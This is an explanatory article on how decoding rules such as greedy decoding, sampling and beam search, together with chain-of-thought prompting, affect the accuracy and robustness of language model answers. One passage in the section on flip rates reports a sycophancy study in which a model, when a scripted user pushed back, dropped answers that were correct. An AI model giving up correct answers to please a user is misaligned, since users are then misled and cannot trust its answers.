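# Beam Search, Chain-of-Thought and the Robustness of Language Model Outputs

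## What do decoding and robustness mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Decoding is the procedure that turns those probabilities into text, and different procedures can produce different answers from the same model. Engineers can also improve a trained model's output without retraining it by having it write out its reasoning, running it several times and taking a vote, searching among partial solutions, or asking it to check its own work. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys these as "inference-time" methods, where inference means running a model after its training has ended.

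Robustness is the extent to which an answer stays correct when the model is run again or when the question's wording, the settings or the user's intentions change. A model can score well on a test without being robust, so robustness has to be measured separately.

### From probabilities to a text

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. For each token $v$ the network computes a score $z_v$, the token's logit, and a formula named the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

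$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Decoding picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes a fresh distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities along the way:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the text they form has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. A high probability means that the text is typical of the language the model learned from. Aboulalaâ stresses that it does not mean the text is true.

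Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a weak model might split all the probability among four tokens: Sydney 0.50, Canberra 0.30 (the right answer), Melbourne 0.15 and Perth 0.05. These numbers are invented.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it writes "Sydney" every time. It also looks only one step ahead, and the best token now can lead into a less probable text overall; beam search, which keeps several partial texts going at once, is an attempt to fix that. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after some adjustment. The commonest adjustment is the temperature $T$, which divides the logits:

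$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} \propto P(v)^{1/T}$$

At $T=1$ nothing changes. As $T$ approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding, and as $T$ grows all tokens become equally likely. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, throws away the others and rescales what is left so that it adds up to one. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, does the same with the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$. On the Australian example the rules give these chances of writing each token (rounded):

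| Rule | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

No row puts Canberra ahead of Sydney, because all of these rules keep the model's own ranking. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) similarly notes that temperature changes how widely decoding explores but not the model's knowledge. Sampling does at least produce the right answer some of the time, but its answers vary from one run to the next.

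Aboulalaâ argues for cutting off the tail because drawing one implausible token derails the rest of the text, which the model conditions on that token. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, the chance of drawing at least one over 500 tokens is $1-0.97^{500}$, which is practically 1. The arithmetic is right, but the derailing is more of an assertion, since an odd word in an essay may do no harm, while a wrong digit in a sum probably will.

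Top-k is also weak because $k$ stays fixed while the distribution changes shape. After "The capital of France is", one token may hold nearly all the probability, but $k=50$ still lets in 49 poor candidates. Top-p adapts to the shape of the distribution. Both methods still need tuning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that sampling with too small a $k$ or $p$ behaves much like greedy decoding, and that too large a value can produce degenerate text.

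Most experiments on decoding assume that the user can set the temperature, but some recent commercial models no longer allow this. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore temperature, top-p and top-k. Users set an effort level instead. The vendor must still use some decoding rule, but outside researchers can no longer set the temperature of these models to zero to reduce random variation between runs.

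### Chain-of-thought and reasoning models

A chain-of-thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved examples before each question. One question describes a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers. When the examples also included the reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt can also lead a model to write out its reasoning, without any examples.

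A reasoning model writes a chain of thought without being asked. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the early examples. Developers usually train these models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when, for example, a simple program finds the final answer correct. The network has much the same structure as an ordinary chat model's. In current systems, the length of the chain often varies between requests. For example, AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to running Claude models on Amazon's cloud, describes a mode that adjusts the amount of reasoning to the complexity of the question.

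*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "decoding" for procedures that transform a model's output distributions into output sequences. By this definition, chain-of-thought is a form of prompting and does not count as decoding. Without a chain, the answer $a$ to a question $x$ comes from $P(a \mid x)$. With one, the model first generates a chain $c$, and the answer then comes from a different distribution, $P(a \mid x, c)$. Suppose the weak model first writes that Sydney is the largest city but that the federal parliament sits in Canberra. The probability of "Canberra" could then rise from 0.30 to nearly 1, and no method in the table above can do that. Beam search leaves the distributions unchanged and changes how tokens are picked from them.

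So the two choices are separate, and anyone can combine them. Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding in their experiments. The choices do overlap a little, though. *Beyond Tokens* cites work in which changing the decoding rule, with no special prompt, produced chains of reasoning.

Beam search and chain-of-thought are both inference-time strategies, and surveys sometimes group them together. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) list beam search, chain-of-thought and rethinking as ways to secure the quality of generation, and count them as robustness improvements. This classification organizes the literature but does not establish that the strategies improve robustness. That requires empirical testing, and the answer may well depend on the kind of robustness in question.

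### Four meanings of robustness

Zhang and colleagues define robustness as the ability to maintain performance, consistency and reliability across a wide range of prompts. The term can refer to at least four different properties, and a model can have one without another.

The most familiar kind of robustness is stability when the input changes but its meaning does not, as with a typo, a paraphrase or a reordered list of options. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, swapped medical terms for everyday ones in a set of 300 health-related items, and the accuracy of four small models fell by an average of 1.4 percentage points. When they instead put a false health claim before the question, with a disclaimer that it was unsupported, accuracy fell by 7.2 points, although the right answers had not changed.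 The false claim doesn't fit neatly into this kind of robustness, because it could come from a confused patient or from someone trying to mislead the model.

A model can also give different answers to the same question, because of sampling or a changed setting. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish this from sensitivity to rewording. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared how many answers changed when the researchers reordered the options with how many changed when they repeated the question unchanged. Reordering changed clearly more answers than repetition for only one of the models compared, GPT-6 Luna. Some apparent sensitivity to the input may therefore be ordinary variation between runs, and researchers can't tell the two apart unless they also repeat the unchanged question.

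Errors can also arise inside the generated text. A model generates each line from the text before it, so a mistake in line three becomes part of the input for line four. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) measured how often changes to the question and to the chain-of-thought altered models' answers on four sets of questions. (Here "self-consistency" does not refer to the voting method of the same name.) At zero perturbation strength, where a robust model should hardly ever change its answer, changes to the question altered more than 20% of answers in many cases, while changes to the chain-of-thought altered almost none. A model that keeps its answer when the chain is rewritten may be robust, or it may make little use of the chain. Stronger changes to the chain generally altered more answers, which suggests that the models were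 not ignoring it altogether.

Deliberate manipulation differs from random typos because an attacker tries many changes and keeps the one that works. Robustness to attack depends on the worst case, so the formal definition in Zhang and colleagues takes a maximum over all permitted perturbations. An average over random typos is a poor guide to that maximum. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their reliability scores and test only natural variation and incidental faults.

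### Measuring it

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but only 76 of the perturbed versions. The accuracy drop is 4 percentage points, and the relative drop is $1 - 76/80$, or 5%. *PromptRobust* (2023), a benchmark of adversarial prompts, introduced the relative measure because baseline accuracy varies so much across models and tasks. For a model that starts at 10 correct answers, the same 4-point drop is a relative drop of 40%.

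Neither number shows how many individual answers changed. Say that 8 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \frac{8-4}{100} = 4\%, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{8+4}{100} = 12\%.$$

The model would also end at 76 if it lost 24 correct answers and gained 20, for a flip rate of 44%. The flip rate can't be higher at that final score, because only 20 answers were wrong to begin with. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* points out that a model that stays accurate can flip only a few answers, so a low flip rate is partly a sign of high accuracy.

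Definitions of the flip rate vary. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) counts only changes between right and wrong answers, and the 12% follows that definition. Zhao and Yang count every changed answer. If 5 of the 16 questions that the model got wrong both times changed from one wrong option to another, the flip rate by their definition would be 17%. On multiple-choice tests in the study by Dutta and colleagues, including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the flip counts by 20 to 40%.

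A model's accuracy often stays steady while many of its answers flip. Dutta and colleagues compressed language models to make them cheaper to run, and accuracy mostly stayed within 1% of the original while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Adding random noise to the weights of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, moved its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 49.4% to 49.0% and flipped 8.2% of the answers. They attribute the flips to near-ties, where the best and second-best options have almost the same probability and a slight disturbance can swap them. By their account, near-ties are more common among the answers a model gets wrong, so roughly as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong. Rewording a question differs from compressing a model, but it would probably swap near-tied options too. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026)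 found, with a larger Llama 3 model, that prompts of similar accuracy could have very different flip rates.

A flip rate also doesn't distinguish wrong answers that become right from right answers that become wrong. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays in which a scripted user pushed back on an answer from one of eleven leading models. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without any written work. Correct answers gained and lost therefore need separate counts.

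With more than two wordings, entropy is handier. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, ask a model to classify the same item under many rewordings and compute

$$S = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c$$

where $C$ is the number of possible answers and $p_c$ is the average probability of answer $c$ across the rewordings. If every wording gives the same answer, $S$ is 0; if the answers spread evenly over all the options, it is 1. With four options and ten wordings, of which seven give A and three give B, $S$ is about 0.44. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) applies the same idea, without the division by $\ln C$, to repeated runs of one question.

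The formula doesn't use correct answers, so it needs no expensive labels, but it also gives a perfect score to a model that always answers "Sydney". That model's flip rate, entropy and accuracy drop are all zero, and its relative drop is undefined (0/0). Rabanser and colleagues designed their consistency score to behave the same way. They run each task several times, take the share of successes $\hat p$ and compute $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, which is 0 when the model succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. They want to measure reliability independently of ability, because they think an engineer can plan around a system that fails in expected ways.

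Less extreme cases occur in real data. Errica and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B one example per class and had it sort encyclopedia entries and scientific papers by topic. The entropy was 0.030 on both tasks, but the F1 score, a measure related to accuracy, was 0.83 on the encyclopedia entries and 0.58 on the papers.

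## When does beam search make outputs more accurate?

Beam search keeps several partial texts as it generates, while greedy decoding keeps only one. The number of texts kept, $k$, is called the beam width, and beam search with $k=1$ is the same as greedy decoding. Bruce Lowerre introduced beam search in 1976 for speech recognition. It usually finds more probable texts than greedy decoding, but whether those texts are more accurate depends on the task and the model.

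### How the search works

The search repeats a short cycle:

1. Extend every partial text in the beam by every token in the vocabulary. With $k=5$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, this makes 250,000 candidates.
2. Score each candidate by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities.
3. Keep the $k$ candidates with the highest scores and discard the others for good.
4. Stop when enough texts have reached an end-of-text token, or when they hit a length limit, and return the best one.

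The score of a partial text is

$$s(w_1,\dots,w_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum and leaves the ranking unchanged. It also avoids multiplying hundreds of small numbers, whose product would soon round to zero.

Suppose the first token can be A, with probability 0.55, or B, with probability 0.45. The best continuation of A has probability 0.4, and the best continuation of B has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. Beam search with $k=2$ keeps and extends both tokens, so it finds the text that starts with B, which has probability 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities are −1.51 and −0.90.

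Beam search can make the same kind of mistake as greedy decoding, only less often. In *BEAR*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that recommends films and shows by generating their titles. The first word is "A" with probability 0.45, "The" with 0.30 and "Bocchi" with 0.25. The full title "Bocchi the Rock!" has the highest probability of any title, 0.23, but a beam of width 2 drops it at the first word because it keeps only "A" and "The". Among items that users chose next and that the model ranked in its top ten by total probability, a beam of width 10 lost 88% on a dataset of books and 84% on one of toys. The researchers then changed the training so that each token of the right title would rank among the top $k$ at its own step, and recommendations improved by an average of 12.5% over competing training methods.

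Raw scores also favor short texts, because every extra token adds a negative number. The usual remedy is to divide the score by a power of the length:

$$s_{\text{norm}}=\frac{1}{T^{\alpha}}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 0.6 to 1.0 for $\alpha$. If a 4-token answer scores −2.0 and an 8-token answer scores −3.0, the short one wins on the raw score. With $\alpha=1$, the scores become −0.50 and −0.375, and the long one wins. With $\alpha=0.6$, they become −0.87 and −0.86, and the long one wins only narrowly. The choice of $\alpha$ can therefore change which answer the user sees.

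The stopping rule also matters, and papers often don't report it. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions in use. Popular software libraries set finished texts aside and stop once they have $k$ of them. Much of the research literature assumes a version that keeps finished texts in the beam, where unfinished ones can still push them out, and stops only when all $k$ are complete. On English-to-Polish translation, both versions clearly beat greedy decoding, with quality scores of 52.1 and 52.7 against 46.0. But on one news summarization dataset, greedy decoding scored 30.7 for overlap with human-written summaries, the library version 30.3 and the other version 28.0. The library version scored 31.2 when it stopped after half as many finished texts. Whether a study finds that beam search helps or hurts summarization may therefore depend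 partly on the stopping rule.

### Results on accuracy

The broadest comparison dates from 2024. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, ran fourteen decoding methods on Llama-2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. They tested both the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat model, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions. For each method and dataset they reported the best result over a range of settings. These are some of the scores for greedy decoding and beam search (higher is better, and the scales differ between rows):

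| Task | Base, greedy | Base, beam | Chat, greedy | Chat, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.87 | 17.21 | 24.79 | 28.81 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 17.80 | 19.40 | 17.20 | 21.60 |
| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 62.90 | 64.37 | 50.61 | 52.99 |
| German to English | 28.80 | 30.14 | – | – |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSUM) | 27.21 | 21.88 | 16.42 | 16.96 |
| Longer news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 23.43 | 20.69 | 22.59 | 23.71 |
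| Share of stated facts that are correct (FActScore) | – | – | 44.74 | 47.80 |
| Continuing a news article (Wikinews) | 40.10 | 41.33 | 58.34 | 71.01 |

On the base model, beam search did better than greedy decoding on eight of the eleven datasets with a fairly definite target. It did worse on both summarization datasets and on translation from English to Chinese. On the chat model, it did better than greedy decoding on all twelve datasets.

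The margins should be read with some caution, because beam search's score on each dataset is the better of two widths, 4 and 8, while greedy decoding has nothing to tune. Some gains also amount to only a few more correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the base model went from 12.80% to 15.24%, which is four more problems. The gain on GSM8K is more reliable, at 44 more problems out of 1,319.

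Beam search, like greedy decoding, does poorly at open-ended writing. Both methods scored about 40 on the base model's Wikinews score, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, while plain temperature sampling scored 95. Shi and colleagues read the outputs and found a great deal of repetition. A sentence that repeats the one before it is very probable, so searching for probable text does not exclude it.

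They suggest that the randomness of sampling may also add false statements, since the three best methods on FActScore were all deterministic. But randomness can't be the whole explanation, because greedy decoding is also deterministic and scored below four of the six sampling methods on that test.

A puzzle with a single right answer suits beam search well. In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained a model from scratch on Sudoku solutions, each written in the order a solver program filled the cells. The model solved 87.18% of new puzzles completely. Beam search raised this to 91.36% at width 3 and 94.21% at width 5. The hard part was choosing which cell to fill next, since the model got 99.02% of cells right when the solver supplied the position. Beam search probably helped because it considered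 more than one choice of cell, and a poor choice tends to make the model less certain of the digits that follow, which lowers the total score.

Newer tests on general-purpose models are less favorable to beam search. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, questions about charts. Greedy decoding answered 83.12% correctly, compared with 80.99%, 81.41% and 81.30% for beam search at widths of 3, 5 and 10. Even the best width gave about 33 fewer correct answers out of 1,920. This result covers only one model and one dataset. *p-less Sampling* (2025) compared greedy decoding with beam search at widths of 3 and 5 on Mistral-7B, another small model, and the results were mixed.

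### Why the choice matters less after alignment training

Alignment training, which turns a base model into a chat model, shrinks the differences between decoding methods. On MBPP, the fourteen methods' scores ranged from 7.80 to 21.20 with the base model, but only from 16.00 to 21.60 with the chat model.

Shi and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. One is that the chat model is more confident. They measured the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. On GSM8K it was 1.05 for the base model, which is like choosing among two or three equally likely tokens at each step, and 0.27 for the chat model, which is close to having no choice. If one token holds nearly all the probability, greedy decoding, beam search and sampling will mostly pick it, so their outputs rarely diverge. The chat model also repeated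 itself much less, and repetition is the worst failure of greedy decoding and beam search in open-ended writing. Finally, the chat model tended to write in a more regular structure, such as a list of points, which may leave sampling less room to vary the text.

The choice of decoding method also matters less in larger models. The spread between methods on GSM8K, as a percentage of the average score, was 23% for the 7B base model and 12% for the 70B base model. For the 70B chat model it was 2%, and beam search scored slightly lower than greedy decoding (50.87 against 51.93).

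The pattern seems to extend to some recent models. *3DCodeBench* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 models on writing programs that build 3D objects, at temperatures from 0 to 2. For the Pro and Flash models, results at 0, 0.7 and 1.0 were too close to tell apart, and only those at the maximum of 2.0 were clearly worse. However, the smaller models wrote much longer reasoning at temperature 0, which increased their cost.

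A decoding method can also be robust in the sense that it works well without being tuned for each task. A user who doesn't know which questions are coming can't pick the best settings for each, so Shi and colleagues also gave each method one fixed setting for all datasets. The average score of temperature sampling, relative to the best score on each dataset, fell by 11.59% on the base model and 3.90% on the chat model. Beam search on the chat model performed well and barely depended on its settings. However, it took 1.13 to 1.41 times as long as greedy decoding on a single graphics card, and the gap grew with the length of the text. Temperature sampling can be improved by running the model repeatedly and taking the most frequent answer. With 20 samples per question, it reached 36.92% on GSM8K with the chat model, well above beam search's 28.81%, but this took much more computation.

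### Using beams to measure confidence

Beams are also useful for estimating how unsure a model is. Someone who can tell which answers are shaky can hold them back or have a person check them. A common approach is to draw $M$ extra answers at random and see how far they disagree with the answer $y_*$ that the model gave:

$$\hat U_{\text{sample}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1-s(y^{(i)},y_*)\bigr)$$

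Here $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, which a separate model computes from the meaning of the two texts.

With short answers, many of the samples are copies. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. When the answer was two to four tokens long, about 30 to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. The estimate also changes from run to run, because the samples do. They propose taking the $M$ answers from beam search, which are always distinct, and weighting each by its probability:

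$$\hat U_{\text{beam}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\bigl(1-s(b^{(i)},y_*)\bigr),\qquad w_i=\frac{p(b^{(i)})}{\sum_{j}p(b^{(j)})}$$

Without the weights, an answer with probability 0.001 would count as much as one with probability 0.6.

The weak model from the Australian example shows the trade-off. It gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.50, so its true uncertainty about that answer is 0.5 (counting any other city as completely different). With $M=2$, the beams are Sydney and Canberra, with weights of 0.625 and 0.375. The estimate is therefore always 0.375, which is too low because it ignores Melbourne and Perth. Two random samples give the right value on average, but each run gives 0, 0.5 or 1, and half of all runs give 0 or 1. The mean squared error is 0.016 for the beams and 0.125 for the samples.

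In general, then, the beam estimate has a bias and no noise, and the sampling estimate has noise and no bias. Let $m$ be the total probability that the beams hold, $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ the average dissimilarity inside and outside the beams, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the dissimilarity over all answers. The beam estimate has the smaller error when

$$(1-m)\,\lvert\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}\rvert<\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

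Nobody can compute $\mu_{\text{out}}$ in practice, because there are too many possible answers. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore derive a simpler condition, which they present as sufficient whatever the distribution looks like:

$$m>1-\frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

For $M=10$ the beams must hold more than 0.842 of the probability, and 22.7% of the TriviaQA examples met this.

The simpler condition doesn't quite guarantee that beam search is more accurate than sampling. The proof substitutes the largest possible value of $\sigma$, 1/2, but the guarantee must also hold for smaller values. Suppose all ten beams are wordings of the same answer and together hold 0.9 of the probability, while the other 0.1 belongs to answers with a different meaning. The beam estimate is 0 and the true value is 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01. Ten random samples have a mean squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.009, so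 sampling is slightly more accurate even though 0.9 is above the threshold. Since $\sigma^2$ is always at least $m(1-m)(\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}})^2$, a threshold of $M/(M+1)$, or 0.909 for ten beams, is sufficient. The correction is small, and most TriviaQA questions don't meet either threshold, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

The results for short answers look good. The researchers tested five uncertainty measures on six small models and six sets of questions, with ten candidate answers per question. They scored each measure by how well it separated good answers from bad ones, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Switching the simplest measure from samples to beams raised the score from 0.505 to 0.543 on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.206 to 0.252 on the instruction-trained Gemma 3 4B. On the base version of Qwen 3 8B, the score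 barely changed (0.477 to 0.478). Many of the individual gains are within the margin of error, but beams scored higher in twenty-nine of the thirty pairings of measure and model and tied in the other, which is hard to attribute to luck.

Beam search's advantage disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens, where samples repeat less. This makes beam search useful for questions about names and dates, but gives no reason to expect the same gain for an essay or a chain-of-thought. Low uncertainty also doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct.

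Beam search has also helped catch false statements in longer texts. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) presents ConFactCheck, a checker that picks out the names, dates and numbers in a text, generates a question about each, has a language model answer the questions, and compares the answers with the original text. In the paper's example, the text gives Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006, but the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, so the checker flags the dates. A further step flags facts that the model regenerated with low confidence.

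The researchers ran the checker with greedy decoding and with a beam of width 5. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 means that it finds every false text without a false alarm. Beam search raised the score on all three sets of questions:

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, greedy | Llama 3.1 8B, beam | Qwen2.5 7B, greedy | Qwen2.5 7B, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
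| HotpotQA | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| WebQA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Gupta and colleagues think that looking at several paths leads the model to the right fact more often. They didn't test this explanation separately, and the biographies showed no gain.

### Where beam search survives

Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Tokens*, consider beam search a good fit when output length is fairly predictable, as in translation, and a worse fit for dialogue and stories. Aboulalaâ writes that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned it by 2026, but gives no figures.

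Beam search is still standard in translation, usually with a width of 3 to 5. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) used Meta's NLLB-200 model to translate from English into 124 languages at widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Roughly half of the languages did best at 7, so using a single width for all of them gives some languages worse translations than they could get. The researchers couldn't predict from a language's grammar whether it would gain from a wider beam. They stopped at 7 because earlier work had found that very wide beams make translations worse.

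Beam search is also used now for recommendation, because a system like the one in *BEAR* needs a ranked list of titles and a beam supplies one directly. *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) is about a variant that forces chosen words to appear in the output. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses beam search to estimate how much of its training text a model can reproduce almost word for word.

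All of these uses need access to the model's next-token probabilities, and commercial providers have been restricting even the simpler decoding settings. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, and does not accept top-k, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Its successor, Fable 5.1, returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default, according to LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests to many providers. The Chinese company Moonshot AI fixes temperature and top-p for the K2.6 model on its Kimi platform and returns one output per request.

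The settings that OpenAI lets developers change vary by model, and its developer reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that newer reasoning models in particular may not support every setting. On the company's developer forum, a user in the thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 because the model accepts only 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when reasoning is turned off. Google has been more permissive, and Gemini 3 allowed any temperature from 0 to 2 in the *3DCodeBench* tests. None of these settings controls beam width, so developers who want beam search generally have to run a model with downloadable weights themselves.

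## Why can a more probable output be a worse one?

A wider beam usually finds more probable texts, but they are not always better. Between 2017 and 2020, machine translation researchers found that very wide beams made translations worse and that a perfect search often produced no translation at all.

### Search errors and model errors

A search error occurs when the decoder misses the most probable text. Greedy decoding made one in the earlier example with tokens A and B, where it missed the more probable text that started with B. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, defines a model error as giving a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. The weak model that ranks Sydney above Canberra makes a model error, which no search can fix.

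A search error can cancel out a model error. Suppose a model gives a good translation a probability of 0.02 and an empty one 0.03. A decoder that misses the empty translation returns the good one, but a decoder that always finds the most probable output returns the empty one. Better search can therefore make translations worse, because it removes search errors that were compensating for model errors.

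Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam width of translation systems from Edinburgh for eight language pairs. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. In almost every case, quality fell when the beam was wider than the best width. Wider beams had generally helped older statistical systems. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the effect its usual name.

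It is not confined to translation. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, tested three tasks at widths from 1 (greedy decoding) to 250. All the scores measure overlap with text that people wrote:

| Task | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 25.27 | 26.00 | 26.11 | 25.11 | 23.09 | 21.38 |
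| English to French | 40.15 | 40.77 | 40.83 | 40.52 | 38.64 | 35.03 |
| Summarization | 33.56 | 34.22 | 34.16 | 34.01 | 33.67 | 33.23 |
| Image captions | 29.66 | 32.36 | 31.96 | 30.04 | 29.87 | 29.79 |

Beam widths of 3 and 5 beat greedy decoding on every task. At a width of 250, the translation systems scored about five points below their best, while summarization scored only one point below its best. Someone using the usual widths of 3 to 5 would hardly notice the problem.

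### Empty outputs and the bias towards short texts

Even a beam of 250 explores a tiny part of the possible texts, so these results don't show what the most probable text looks like. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used an exact search to find that text. Each extra token lowers a text's probability, so once a partial text is less probable than some finished text, the search can drop it and all its continuations. This avoids having to check every text, which would be impossible. Beam search supplies the first finished text for comparison.

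They translated 2,169 English sentences into German:

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search scored well only because it failed to find these empty translations. Increasing the beam width to 100 hardly improved the search, which still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. A larger and more heavily optimized model did better, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

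This happens because raw scores are biased towards short texts, and the bias does more harm as the right translation gets longer. Suppose a model gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.7, and gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001 at the start. A good translation of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.028, well above the empty translation's 0.001, but one of 20 tokens has a probability of only 0.0008. Stahlberg and Byrne's results follow this pattern, with the empty translation being the most probable for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

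A narrow beam avoids this problem because it drops the end-of-text token at the first step, where several other tokens are more probable, but a wider beam can keep that token. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) widened the beam of a Russian-to-English system from 10 to 1,000, and its score fell by more than 20 BLEU points. The output had less than a third of the words it should have, and 37.3% of the translations were empty.

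Banning empty translations doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be longer than a quarter of its source sentence, many were only slightly longer than that. Dividing the log-probability by the length, the remedy from the previous section, works better. In the example above, the empty translation then scores −6.9 and the 20-token one −0.36.

On the 48% of sentences included in this comparison, length normalization raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Ordinary beam search of width 10, without normalization, scored 37.0. Exact search also scored 37.0 when restricted to texts of the same length as the beam's output. Most of exact search's loss in quality on this test therefore came from the length of its outputs, and the errors beam search makes among texts of equal length seem to do little harm.

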